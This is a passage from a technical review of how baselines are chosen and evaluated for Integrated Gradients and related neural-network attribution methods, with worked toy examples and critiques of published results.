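Researchers have tried to remove the need for a domain expert to choose the baseline. They have drawn baselines at random from the training data, computed them from the network, changed the path from baseline to input so that the baseline matters less, and used methods with no explicit baseline. Some of these approaches fix known faults, such as Integrated Gradients (IG) giving black pixels a score of zero when the baseline is black. But most still rely on domain knowledge through the dataset or a default setting.

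### Expected Gradients

Expected Gradients averages IG over a baseline distribution, usually the training data. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* and the paper that introduced the method, *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, both write it as a single average:

EGᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

E is the average over baselines x′ drawn from the dataset and fractions α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The attributions sum to F(x) minus the average output on the baselines.

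For each sample, Expected Gradients draws a baseline and one random point on its path, so it needs only one gradient instead of a full IG run for every baseline.

Take the market stall, which sold 2 crates at 3 euros today. Suppose its records contain two days, one with 1 crate at 3 euros and one with 4 crates at 1 euro. The full IG scores for crates and price were 3 and 0 from the first day and −4 and 6 from the second, so the exact averages are −0.5 and 3. Four random samples might look like this:

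| Baseline drawn | α | Point on the path | Crates | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0.4 | (1.4, 3) | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0 × 1.4 = 0 |
| (4, 1) | 0.2 | (3.6, 1.4) | −2 × 1.4 = −2.8 | 2 × 3.6 = 7.2 |
| (4, 1) | 0.9 | (2.2, 2.8) | −2 × 2.8 = −5.6 | 2 × 2.2 = 4.4 |
| (1, 3) | 0.7 | (1.7, 3) | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0 × 1.7 = 0 |
| Average | | | −0.6 | 2.9 |

The estimates sum to 2.3, but the exact total is 2.5 (today's 6 euros minus the average of 3.5). With real photographs, the error shrinks slowly. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used 500 samples per image and found that Expected Gradients approached completeness more slowly than IG with one baseline, because it has to average over baselines as well as along the path.

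Expected Gradients was designed for use in training, where developers can penalise a network for implausible attributions, such as very different scores for neighbouring pixels. Doing this with IG had taken up to 30 times as long as ordinary training. With Expected Gradients, one sample per training example was enough, because the errors average out over many examples. Explaining a single prediction still takes many samples, because there are no other examples to average over.

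The paper that introduced Expected Gradients also compared attribution methods on simulated data with correlated features, using 18 measures of whether a method finds the important ones. Expected Gradients scored higher than IG on 17 of them, but the margins were small. On one measure, for example, Expected Gradients scored 3.731, IG 3.667 and the plain gradient 0.096. The paper reports a p-value of 0.00007, but this assumes that the 18 measures are independent, and many are close variants of one another. The results are evidence of at most a slight advantage for Expected Gradients.

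### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad, a method for cleaning up speckled attribution maps, adds random noise to an image several times, computes the gradients for each noisy copy, and averages them. "Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines" points out how close this is to Expected Gradients with a Gaussian baseline, x′ = x + ε, where ε is the noise. Expected Gradients then averages

−εᵢ × ∂F(x + (1 − α)ε)/∂xᵢ

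and the version of SmoothGrad that multiplies gradients by the input averages

(xᵢ + εᵢ) × ∂F(x + ε)/∂xᵢ

Expected Gradients and SmoothGrad both use gradients at noisy copies of the input. Expected Gradients also varies the amount of noise, but the bigger difference is what each method multiplies the gradients by. Expected Gradients uses each pixel's difference from its noisy copy, while SmoothGrad uses the noisy pixel's difference from zero. In a linear model with gradient g, the Expected Gradients average is 0 and the SmoothGrad average is g × xᵢ, which is the score against a baseline of zero, so smoothing the map has not removed that baseline.

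### Which data?

The Distill article asks whether replacing a single baseline with a distribution has "simply postponed the problem." The model of blood sugar risk, |s − 5| / 5, suggests that it largely has. A patient with a blood sugar of 10 has a risk of 1. Because the model has a single feature, the patient's score is this risk minus the average risk of people in the dataset.

| Source of the baselines | Blood sugar | Average risk | Patient's score |
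|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donors | 4.5, 5, 5.5 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Diabetes clinic | 8, 10, 12 | 1 | 0 |

Using the same code, one user finds that the patient's blood sugar is alarming and another finds that it contributes nothing. Both results are correct for the comparison group used, but someone has to decide whether to compare the patient with donors or clinic patients. The default is the model's own training data, which is often whatever was available to its developers. Physicists who average over background events and geneticists who average over shuffled DNA choose their comparison deliberately.

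The user also has to decide whether to draw a baseline's features together or separately. One argument for using whole training images is that they keep the similarity between neighbouring pixels, which uniform noise lacks. In a table of patients, drawing whole rows avoids combinations such as a toddler's height with an adult's weight, which separate draws could produce.

Users of Expected Gradients therefore still need domain knowledge, but they apply it to choosing a dataset instead of a single baseline. The method is still useful because collecting examples of healthy patients is often easier than defining one healthy patient who suits every comparison.

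### Looking for the network's most uncertain input

A baseline could instead come from the network itself. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, argues that black, white and noisy images are uninformative to people but not necessarily to the model. A classifier that separates black images from white ones would treat a black image as perfect evidence for one class. Tan therefore proposes the input that leaves the classifier most uncertain:

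x′ = the x that maximises H(p(x)), where H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities, and H is their entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. A computer can search for this input by starting from some initial input and repeatedly changing its features in the direction that raises the entropy. Each network needs only one search, since the result doesn't depend on the image being explained.

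The search may have many answers. Suppose a classifier looks at two pixels with intensities between 0 and 1 and calculates

F = p₁ + p₂ − 1

A positive F favours "bright", a negative F favours "dark", and the classes are equally likely at F = 0. The grey image (0.5, 0.5) has F = 0, but so do (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the white image (1, 1), a grey baseline gives each pixel an attribution of 0.5, while (1, 0) gives the first pixel 0 and the second 1. The starting point of a search for a baseline with F = 0 could therefore determine which explanation the user sees.

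In the supporting experiments, Tan avoided this by considering only baselines with the same value for every feature. The first experiment used artificial tables in which only certain features determined the class. Tan trained small networks to 100% accuracy, ran IG from each possible baseline value, and compared the scores with the known relevant features. The scores were most accurate near the baseline value with the highest entropy.

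The second used handwritten digits, with 100 test images per network. Nobody knows the correct attributions for these images, so Tan combined the results of several explanation methods into a reference. For two networks, the baseline that agreed best with this reference was almost the same as the point of highest entropy, which was close to zero. For two others, that point was far from zero, and the best baselines shifted towards it without matching it exactly. This supports the proposal, but the reference can be wrong if the explanation methods share the same faults.

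The approach also still works after a simple re-encoding of the data. If every pixel value shifts by the same amount and the network compensates, the point of highest entropy shifts too.

Here the user no longer has to specify an empty input, but the choice now depends on two assumptions. One is that equal class probabilities mean "no information", which is doubtful for a disease that 2% of people have. The other, made in the experiments, is that a neutral input has the same value throughout. This works for a plain grey image, but no real patient has the same number for age, blood pressure and cholesterol.

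### Building baselines from pieces of the input

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, try to bring IG closer to the Shapley value. They divide an image into patches and paste a random selection of them onto a default image to make a baseline. They run IG from many such baselines and average the scores. They choose how many patches to paste so that the average imitates the weights in the Shapley formula.

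The glove example shows the effect. The output is min(x₁, x₂), the number of pairs, for 1 left glove and 3 right gloves. With a default of (0, 0), the possible baselines are as follows:

| Features restored | Baseline | Weight | Score of left gloves | Score of right gloves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Left | (1, 0) | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | (0, 3) | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.75 | 0.25 |

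The new scores lie halfway between those of ordinary IG, 1 and 0, and the Shapley values, 0.5 and 0.5. They still differ from the Shapley values because the method uses IG's straight line to measure what the missing features add. More samples would not close the gap, since the table already includes every possible baseline.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in GridWorld, a small maze game in which they could calculate the Shapley values exactly. Across four versions of the game, with 12 or 20 features and ten repetitions each, the method's ranking of the features was closer to the Shapley ranking than IG's was with a random, zero or average baseline. They also removed the highest-scoring pixels from 500 photographs and checked whether the network's answer changed. On this test, the method performed about as well as zero and average baselines.

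The method turns one default image into many baselines, but a person still has to choose that image, and Liu and colleagues say the choice depends on the task. If the default is black, for example, a black patch of a killer whale looks the same whether or not it has been restored.

### Weighting the candidates

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, start with several baselines and let the network's behaviour decide how much each one counts. Their default set has six: black, white, the median colour of the photograph, the average colour of its four corners, and two images of random noise. For each baseline k, they run IG and mask the highest-scoring pixels until the output falls to a chosen fraction of its original value. If this takes Dₖ pixels, the weight is

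wₖ = (1/Dₖ) / Σⱼ (1/Dⱼ)

A baseline that needs 2,000 masked pixels therefore counts twice as much as one that needs 4,000. This assumes that a baseline is better if masking its top pixels hurts the output sooner.

However, masking a pixel means replacing its value with another, which the user has to supply. In the toy model of a black beetle on a white leaf, F = b − d, the output is 1. A black baseline gives all the credit to the leaf, while a white baseline gives it all to the beetle. Suppose the aim is to halve the output.

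| Masked features become | Features to mask, black baseline | Features to mask, white baseline | Weighted score of leaf | Weighted score of beetle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| White | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

With black masking, covering the leaf lowers the output to 0 at once, but covering the beetle changes nothing because it is already black. White masking has the opposite effect. So the test meant to choose between black and white baselines favours whichever colour the user picked for the mask.

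Tran and colleagues compared their weights with equal weights on seven image networks. Their weights improved a deletion score by 19% to 36%, with the largest gain being a drop from 0.057 to 0.037. This score is lower when removing the top pixels reduces the output faster. Much of this improvement may follow from the design, because the weights are already higher for baselines that do well at almost the same task. An overlap measure improved by 6% to 19%.

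They describe their criterion as needing no domain knowledge, which is true of the formula for the weights. But the list of candidates relies on facts about photographs, such as that the corners usually show background. A candidate based on corners doesn't apply to DNA, and the mask value is itself a baseline.

### Changing the path

Other methods keep the endpoints of IG's path but change the route between them. Guided IG, from 2021, moves only some of the features at each step, starting with those that have the smallest gradients, to keep the path away from regions where the output changes erratically. The path still starts at a baseline the user chooses.

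Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, specify the baseline by its output instead of its features. Their method starts at the input and changes it gradually until the network's class probabilities are as close to equal as possible. It then adds up the gradients along the way, as IG does. The method uses Tan's idea of an uninformative output but searches for a separate endpoint for each image.

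The method spaces its steps by taking the square root of each class probability, which places every possible prediction on a sphere, and following the shortest arc to the uniform prediction. Suppose a two-class network starts at 93.3% and 6.7%. The square roots, 0.966 and 0.259, give a point at an angle of 15 degrees. The uniform prediction is at 45 degrees, so the halfway point is at 30 degrees, or 75% and 25%. At each step, the method searches for a small change to the image that brings the prediction closer to the next target on the arc.

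The method is not guaranteed to reach an image with a uniform prediction. Martino and Tschiatschek measure the remaining distance with a quantity that is 0 for a uniform prediction and about 6.9 for complete certainty among 1,000 classes. Without a limit on how much the image may change per step, this distance averaged 0.15 for the network ResNet-18 and 2.44 for ResNet-50. The limit makes the sums more accurate but tends to leave the prediction further from uniform. Completeness holds for the image that the method reaches, whatever the network predicts for it.

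They compared the method with ten others on six networks that classify photographs. It had the highest average on five of the six for a measure of how well the sizes of the scores match changes in the network's confidence. On ResNet-18, it scored 0.597 and IG scored 0.443. A method that follows a path of blurred images did better on the usual tests of inserting and deleting pixels, perhaps because those tests also used blurring. The new method was also slow, taking 55 seconds per image on ResNet-18, compared with 2.9 seconds for IG with 300 steps.

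Users of this method do not choose an empty image, but the method penalises rough images and rough changes to them. Martino and Tschiatschek call this an image-specific assumption. Without the penalty, the changes were speckled and the main scores were worse. They say that other kinds of data would need a different penalty and separate tests. They also allow other target predictions, such as a tie between two classes, which would make the method contrast those classes. The method therefore still uses domain knowledge, partly in the target prediction and partly in the penalty.

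### A smaller effect of the baseline

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) changes the order in which parts of a picture appear along the path from baseline to input. The method subtracts the baseline from the input and uses singular value decomposition to split the difference into simple patterns ranked by strength. The path adds the strong patterns first, which usually contain the large shapes, and adds fine texture and noise later.

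Take a picture of four pixels, with a black baseline:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top, in the input | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom, in the input | 1 | 0 |
| Top, after the strongest pattern | 1.17 | 0.72 |
| Bottom, after the strongest pattern | 0.72 | 0.45 |

The second pattern corrects the errors and restores the original picture. Along the way, the black pixel turns grey and then black again. In a nonlinear model, this pixel can therefore receive a nonzero score even though it matches the baseline. IG's straight-line path would always give it zero. The top left pixel temporarily becomes brighter than white, a value that no real photograph contains.

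Kim and colleagues tested how much the baseline matters on 500 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-18 and three baselines: zeros, the average colour, and a blurred copy of the input. Their score, for which higher is better, is the result of a test that adds the most important pixels first minus the result of one that removes them first.

| Method | Zeros | Average colour | Blurred copy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
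| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

If these scores can be trusted, a poor choice among the three baselines lowers Spectral IG's score much less than IG's. Much of Spectral IG's advantage also depends on the baseline. With zeros, it scores more than twice as high as IG, but with a blurred copy the two score almost the same. The paper's main comparisons use a black baseline for both methods, and that is the worst of the three for IG.

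The three attribution maps could still differ considerably despite the range of 0.032, because the range describes an average score over 500 images, and two maps can highlight different pixels and score equally well. The attributions must still sum to F(x) − F(x′), so their total changes whenever the output on the baseline does. For a linear model, the path does not affect the attributions. On the toy model of the beetle and the leaf, Spectral IG would still give all the attribution to the leaf with a black baseline and all of it to the beetle with a white one.

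The test also covers only three baselines, all of which people use for photographs, and none adds fine detail that the input lacks. It doesn't include white, noise or other photographs. Kim and colleagues list the fixed baseline among the method's limitations, especially where the right choice is ambiguous. In a small trial on text, the method came close to ordinary IG only when they made its path almost the same as IG's. The method still relies on the baseline to define absence, and its path also assumes that large shapes matter before fine detail.

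### Zero as a hidden baseline

Some methods appear to avoid the problem because they have no setting called "baseline". Multiplying the gradient by the input is one of them, and a short calculation shows where its baseline is. Near the input x, a model is approximately linear, so

F(x) − F(x′) ≈ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

With x′ = 0, each term becomes xᵢ times the gradient, which is the method's score.

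Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backward from neuron to neuron, has the same default in its basic form. If neuron j has relevance Rⱼ, the basic rule gives its input i the share

(xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

where w is the weight of each connection. An input with a value of zero receives nothing. This matches DeepLIFT's Linear rule with every baseline activation set to zero.

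In both methods, whoever decided what zero stands for in the data has also chosen the baseline.

The plain gradient has no baseline, but it describes only how the output responds to tiny changes. Ranking features by their gradients also requires a choice of units. In the house-price model, the gradient is 2 per square metre and 5 per room, so rooms rank first. If the data recorded area in units of ten square metres, the gradient for area would be 20 and area would rank first. Judging which change in area is comparable to an extra room takes knowledge of houses that the gradient doesn't provide.

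### A baseline from covariance

PatternAttribution, which *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) introduced, finds its baseline in the way the data vary. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) describes the reasoning. Each neuron's input x is the sum of a signal, which determines the neuron's output y, and a distractor, which the neuron cancels out. If the two are unrelated, the direction of the signal is

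a = cov(x, y) / var(y)

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together, and var is the variance.

Suppose one microphone records a voice and a hum, and a second records only the hum. A neuron subtracts the second from the first to recover the voice, so y = x₁ − x₂. When the voice is 2 and the hum is 10, the inputs are 12 and 10 and the output is 2. In the data, x₁ varies with the voice and x₂ does not, so a = (1, 0). The signal is a × y = (2, 0), and subtracting it from the input leaves a baseline of (10, 10), which is the hum without the voice.

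| Baseline | Score of first microphone | Score of second microphone |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 12 | −10 |
| (10, 10), from the covariance | 2 | 0 |

The second row better shows where the voice is, although the first shows more clearly that the neuron uses the second microphone to remove the hum. Adding a constant to a microphone's readings changes neither the covariance nor the result, which is why PatternAttribution passed the input invariance tests with shifted digits.

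This baseline depends on the recordings. If people in them always spoke louder when the hum was loud, the second microphone would vary with the voice, and the method would count part of the hum as signal. As *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) explains, the method also finds a separate baseline point for every neuron, so the user has no single baseline input to inspect. As with Expected Gradients, the domain knowledge is now in the dataset, but here it is harder to check.

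### Does FullGrad need no baseline?

FullGrad seems to come closest to avoiding the choice. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, use the fact that a network's output depends on its biases, the constants that its neurons add, as well as on its input. For a network of ReLUs and weighted sums, the output splits exactly into

F(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ × ∂F/∂bⱼ

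where the bⱼ are the biases. Nothing has to be subtracted, and the total is the whole output.

FullGrad does not solve the saturation problem for the feature in the one-feature network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 the output is 1. The gradients with respect to x and the constant inside the ReLU are both 0, so FullGrad attributes the full 1 to the constant outside the ReLU. The attributions sum to the output, but x is assigned 0 even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

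The biases are too important to ignore. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports a network that classified more than 30% of test images correctly from the bias term alone, on a 100-class task. In an image network, many biases act at a particular location, so FullGrad can map their contributions together with those of the pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret stress that this map only approximates the exact split. To make the map readable, the software takes absolute values and rescales the parts before combining them, and it leaves out the biases of the final, fully connected layers. The map therefore does not sum to the output.

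The exact split also depends on what zero represents. The neuron from the earlier example computes 3p + 1 from a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and its counterpart computes 3q + 4 from the same pixel on a scale from −1 to 0. Both output 4 for a white pixel, but the pixel contributes 3 and the bias 1 in the first encoding, while the pixel contributes 0 and the bias 4 in the second.

Sarpong and Commey note that FullGrad's total includes what the biases would produce for an input of zeros, so it differs from the total in completeness, F(x) − F(x′). FullGrad needs no baseline because it breaks down the output for one input instead of explaining how that output differs from another input's. The encoding still determines how much of the output is attributed to the features. According to the 2024 review, nobody yet knows how to adapt the method to tables and text. In a network that reads medical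 records, a bias doesn't correspond to a location in an image, so someone would have to decide which of the patient's measurements should receive its contribution.

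## How can a baseline be judged on a new kind of data?

Someone applying Integrated Gradients (IG) to a new kind of data can usually think of several baselines but has no convention for choosing among them. They could inspect the resulting attributions, remove the highest-scored features to see how far the output falls, or try the candidates on a network that works by known rules. Each of these tests can make a poor baseline look good, but they are still worth doing because they can rule out some candidates. A few quick checks on the baseline itself can rule out more.

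### A convincing map can be wrong

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses a variant of decoy MNIST, an altered version of the MNIST digits, to show why looking at the attribution map is not enough. A patch in the top left corner of each image reveals the digit. Its brightness is 255 × y/9, where y is the digit, so it is black for a 0, grey for a 4 and white for a 9. A network trained on these images was more than 99% accurate. The researchers removed the patch from the test images and confirmed that the network relied heavily on it.

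They then compared two maps. One came from an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and never uses the network. It followed the outline of the digit, as most people would expect of a good explanation. The other came from Expected Gradients, with training images as baselines, and correctly highlighted the corner.

A person comparing baselines by eye could make the same mistake. With a black baseline, IG gives the patch a score of zero in every picture of a 0, because the patch is black in those pictures. Any attribution would fall on the strokes of the digit, so the map would look sensible. Several of the medical studies measured overlap with a region that an expert had marked, and this method has the same weakness.

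Another common check compares the attributions for a trained network with those for a network with random weights. If the two look alike, the attributions may not depend on anything the network learned. The article also gives a counterexample to this check, in which the brightness of noise scattered across each digit encodes the answer. Expected Gradients produced the same kind of map for an accurate network and a random one, so the check would have rejected attributions that may have been correct. The researchers designed the data to produce this result, and they still consider the check informative on ordinary data.

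### Ablation tests need a baseline of their own

An ablation test avoids human judgement about which features should matter. The user replaces the highest-scored features with another value, and if the attributions are good, the output should fall quickly.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* applied this test to 1,000 correctly classified photographs. The researchers ranked the pixels with each of their baselines, and at random as a control. They then replaced the top-ranked pixels with either average values or pixels from a blurred copy of the photograph. Baselines drawn from the training images or from uniform noise did better than most of the others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also replaced pixels by blurring them.

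The blurred baseline's success suggests that the test is circular, because a removed feature needs a new value, and that value is itself a baseline. The problem can be calculated exactly for the house-price model, which adds 2 to the price per square metre and 5 per room. Floor area ranked first with a baseline of zero, and the number of rooms ranked first with the average house as the baseline. The table gives the price after each step as the test replaces the two features in turn.

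| Replacement value | Area replaced first | Rooms replaced first |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 270 → 30 → 0 | 270 → 240 → 0 |
| Average house | 270 → 266 → 251 | 270 → 255 → 251 |

If the test fills in zeros, the zero baseline does best because the predicted price falls faster when area is replaced first. With average values, the price falls faster when rooms are replaced first, so the average-house baseline does best. In every linear model, no baseline can do better than the one that matches the test's fill-in values. This is because replacing feature i with rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), which is the feature's IG score with r as the baseline.

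In a deep network the match is looser, but it may explain part of the results on photographs. Uniform noise averages out to mid-grey, and the training images average out to the mean image, so both baselines resemble the replacements in a test that fills in average values. Their success in tests that use blurring is harder to explain this way. Anyone relying on an ablation test should therefore repeat it with every candidate baseline as the replacement value. The evidence for a baseline is stronger if it also does well with replacements unlike itself.

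In a photograph, a pixel's neighbours reveal much of what it contained, so the same experiment included a test that removed a box around the centre of mass of each attribution map instead of scattered pixels. All the baselines did about equally well on this test, and only slightly better than random. The article suggests that this may be because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph, so even a random map has its centre of mass in the right place.

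Ablated inputs also differ from the data the network was trained on, which is one reason Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted such tests. Retraining the network on ablated data avoids this problem, but the new network may rely on different features from the original, which is also the weakness of the particle physicists' test.

### The replacement value can decide which method wins

People also use ablation tests to compare attribution methods, and these comparisons have the same circularity. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) studies two common versions. Deletion replaces the highest-scored pixels first and adds up the model's outputs along the way, so a low total is better. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the highest-scored pixels first, so a high total is better.

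For a linear model, IG with a baseline of zero, gradient times input and two methods that hide parts of the input all provably get the best possible Deletion score if the test replaces features with zeros. These methods rank features by weight times value, which is how much the output falls when a feature becomes zero.

They then consider a test that adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to each feature. The average effect is half the feature's weight, whatever value the feature had. They conclude that this test favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which rank features by weight alone.

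The second proof seems to have the direction wrong. In the house example, the noise adds an average of 1 to the price through the area and 2.5 through the rooms. If the rooms go first, as in the gradient's ranking, the price becomes 272.5 and then 273.5, a total of 546. If the area goes first, the price becomes 271 and then 273.5, a total of 544.5, which is the better Deletion score. The gradient's ranking would score better if the noise lowered the features, or if the test rewarded large changes in either direction. The broader point still holds, because with added noise the size of the house no longer affects which ranking scores best.

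The evidence for deep networks is experimental. Picard and colleagues used Deletion to rank more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, using the image network ResNet50. They tried 11 replacements for the deleted pixels, including zeros, random colours, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking depended heavily on the replacement. Deletion was just as unreliable with a vision transformer and nine replacements.

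Insertion gave a more stable ranking on ResNet50 but a somewhat less stable one on the transformer. The stability on ResNet50 may not mean much, because about 80% of the Insertion score came from images far from the training data. The test therefore mostly measured how quickly a method could bring the network back to familiar input. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the Deletion score from the Insertion score as a remedy, but this didn't remove the dependence on the replacement either.

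Picard and colleagues want a replacement that removes information while keeping the image close to the training data. They measured information removal by how far the network's raw scores fell, and closeness by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's representation. Among the usual replacements, those that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data.

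Filling the removed region with realistic content from a generative model can leave the evidence in place. Suppose a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it. The attributions correctly highlight the snow, and the test removes it, but the generative model fills the gap with more snow. The network's output hardly changes, so a correct explanation gets a bad score.

The paper's own remedy is to compute a replacement image for each network. The method adjusts an image until the activations entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible, so that the output depends on little except that layer's constants. To keep the image fairly natural, it fixes the strength of the image's coarse and fine patterns at the dataset average and adjusts only how they line up.

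This image did better than the usual replacements on the two measures combined. Some of that advantage is built in, because activations of zero give low raw scores and also limit the distance to the nearest training image. Neither measure shows that the resulting rankings of methods are correct. Using this image also assumes that zero activation means "nothing", which is doubtful for the inner layers of a network. The computed images looked very different for different networks, so comparing two networks this way means using a different replacement for each.

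The two measures may be more useful than the computed image for a new kind of data. Picard and colleagues tested a version of ResNet50 on images made entirely of the usual replacements, and it confidently assigned some of them to a class. A user can check in a few seconds whether a model does the same with any baseline.

### Networks with known rules

The most direct way to test a baseline is to use a network whose workings are already known. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built 14 such networks for chemistry by setting every weight by hand. Each one detects a particular group of atoms, such as a carbon with one hydrogen and a double bond to oxygen. The networks pass messages between bonded atoms, as trained networks for molecules often do. The researchers tested each network on up to five million molecules with its group and more than five million without it, and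 found no errors.

If IG gives a high score to an atom outside the group, the error must come from IG or its baseline. The researchers measured AUROC, the AUC from the photograph tests, applied here to atoms inside and outside the group. They used two versions of each network, one with its output capped at 1.

| Method | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| IG, baseline of zeros | 0.971 | 0.999 |
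| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Plain gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |

A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The two gradient methods fail on the capped networks because of saturation. Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 capped networks.

These results support a baseline of zeros less strongly than they appear to, because Matuszek and colleagues designed the networks so that zeros would work. An atom whose features are all zero can neither send nor receive messages, so the network calculates the same output as if the atom were not there. Zeros therefore mean "absent" in these networks, though they seemed hard to interpret for molecules.

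They also built a more conventional network that detects fluorine together with a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen. This network internally encodes oxygen as a row of zeros, so an oxygen atom looks the same as a missing atom. IG therefore gives oxygen no credit, even though the network's output depends on it. IG's AUROC fell to 0.708, and IG did not rank the atoms perfectly in any of 9,999 molecules. A better baseline for oxygen would probably not have fixed everything, because IG also failed to credit the atom next to the fluorine.

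A third design shows that a suitable baseline doesn't guarantee accurate attributions. The researchers added layers that pass information along without changing any prediction on real molecules. The baseline of zeros still meant "absent", but along IG's path the extra layers spread the attribution to neighbouring atoms. IG then ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.6% of molecules, although the average AUROC was 0.97.

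Success on WOMBAT may therefore not transfer to a trained network. Matuszek and colleagues warn against using it as a ranking and say it cannot show how common these failures are in practice. A chemist could at least test whether a trained network shares the useful property of treating zeros as absence, by setting one atom's features to zero, then deleting the atom and its bonds, and comparing the two outputs. If the outputs differ, the network does not have this property.

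### Data without an accepted baseline

In some studies the researchers had nothing like a black image or a shuffled sequence to start from. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, met this problem with only two features. Their method sorts inputs into groups with similar attributions, to find out whether a network uses different features for different cases. They tested it on simulated data with two separate clusters:

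| Cluster | Range of A | Range of B | What decides the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | Whether A is above 1 |
| Second | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 | Whether B is above 4 |

One experiment used a small network trained to 99% accuracy. LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around each input, recovered groups of 953 and 1,047 from 2,000 cases, close to the true even split. Group sizes varied greatly with the baseline under Integrated Gradients, while both group sizes and feature importance varied with it under DeepLIFT.

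Ibrahim and colleagues saw no natural baseline, so they searched for one with a neutral prediction. Integrated Gradients then split the cases into a group of 610, explained mostly by A, and a group of 1,390, explained almost entirely by B. The true split was even in one of their experiments and three to one in favour of A in another, so this result matches neither.

The likely reason is the layout of the data. The point (1, 1) is neutral for the first cluster, because A is exactly on the dividing line. But a case from the second cluster, such as (3.2, 4.8), differs from it by 2.2 in A and 3.8 in B, and the path between them crosses a gap with no training data. With a baseline of (4, 4), the path would stay inside the second cluster, where A has no effect, so A would score about zero if the network had learned the rule. Each cluster therefore needs its own baseline, but to choose these baselines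 the user would already have to know about the clusters, which the analysis was supposed to reveal.

The same researchers left IG and DeepLIFT out of a test on iris flower measurements because the data had no clear baseline. On a mushroom dataset with 23 descriptive features, the top features changed only slightly when the baseline changed. Sensitivity to the baseline evidently varies between datasets, so users have to measure it on their own data.

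What counts as normal is much clearer for electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) trained a network to recognise physical exertion from ECGs. They rejected a baseline of zeros because no heart produces a signal that is zero throughout. Cardiologists compare a recording with one made at rest, so the researchers took their baseline from recordings made at rest.

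A resting ECG used as a baseline can still give misleading scores if its heartbeats don't line up with those in the input. For example, a made-up model might add up five readings, in which a heartbeat appears as a single spike.

| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Resting baseline | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attributions | 0 | 0 | −5 | 6 | 0 |
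| Resting baseline, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Attributions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The heartbeat is slightly stronger during exertion than at rest, and only the last row shows this clearly. Both sets of attributions pass the completeness check. As an illustration, Getnet and colleagues compare two stretches of running with the same stretch of sitting, and the different offsets lead to inconsistent attributions.

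Their solution is to slide the resting recording by up to one heartbeat, multiply each of its readings by the matching reading in the input, and keep the position where the sum of the products has the largest absolute value. With this baseline, the highest scores fell on the P and T waves, the smaller bumps before and after the main spike. Sliding doesn't change the heart rate, though. Someone whose heart beats 60 times a minute at rest and 150 times while running has four beats in one four-second recording and ten in the other, and no shift can align them all. Whether a resting baseline is suitable also depends on the question being asked. If a patient's heart condition shows up in their own resting ECG, IG would give its signs little or no credit because the baseline already contains them.

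Baselines are even harder to judge on brain recordings. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) studied electroencephalograms (EEGs) from 70 people with depression and 70 healthy volunteers. Each input was two seconds of signal from 19 electrodes, sampled 200 times per second. The researchers trained five copies of a network on different subsets of the participants and applied five explanation methods, including IG and Deep SHAP.

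The methods agreed in part, repeatedly highlighting frontal, temporal and posterior areas, especially on the right side of the head. IG's results largely agreed with those of methods that measure how the output changes when the signal is disturbed, while Deep SHAP's differed from the others. Šarčević and Frid treat their results as exploratory, partly because researchers have not agreed on an EEG marker of depression to check them against.

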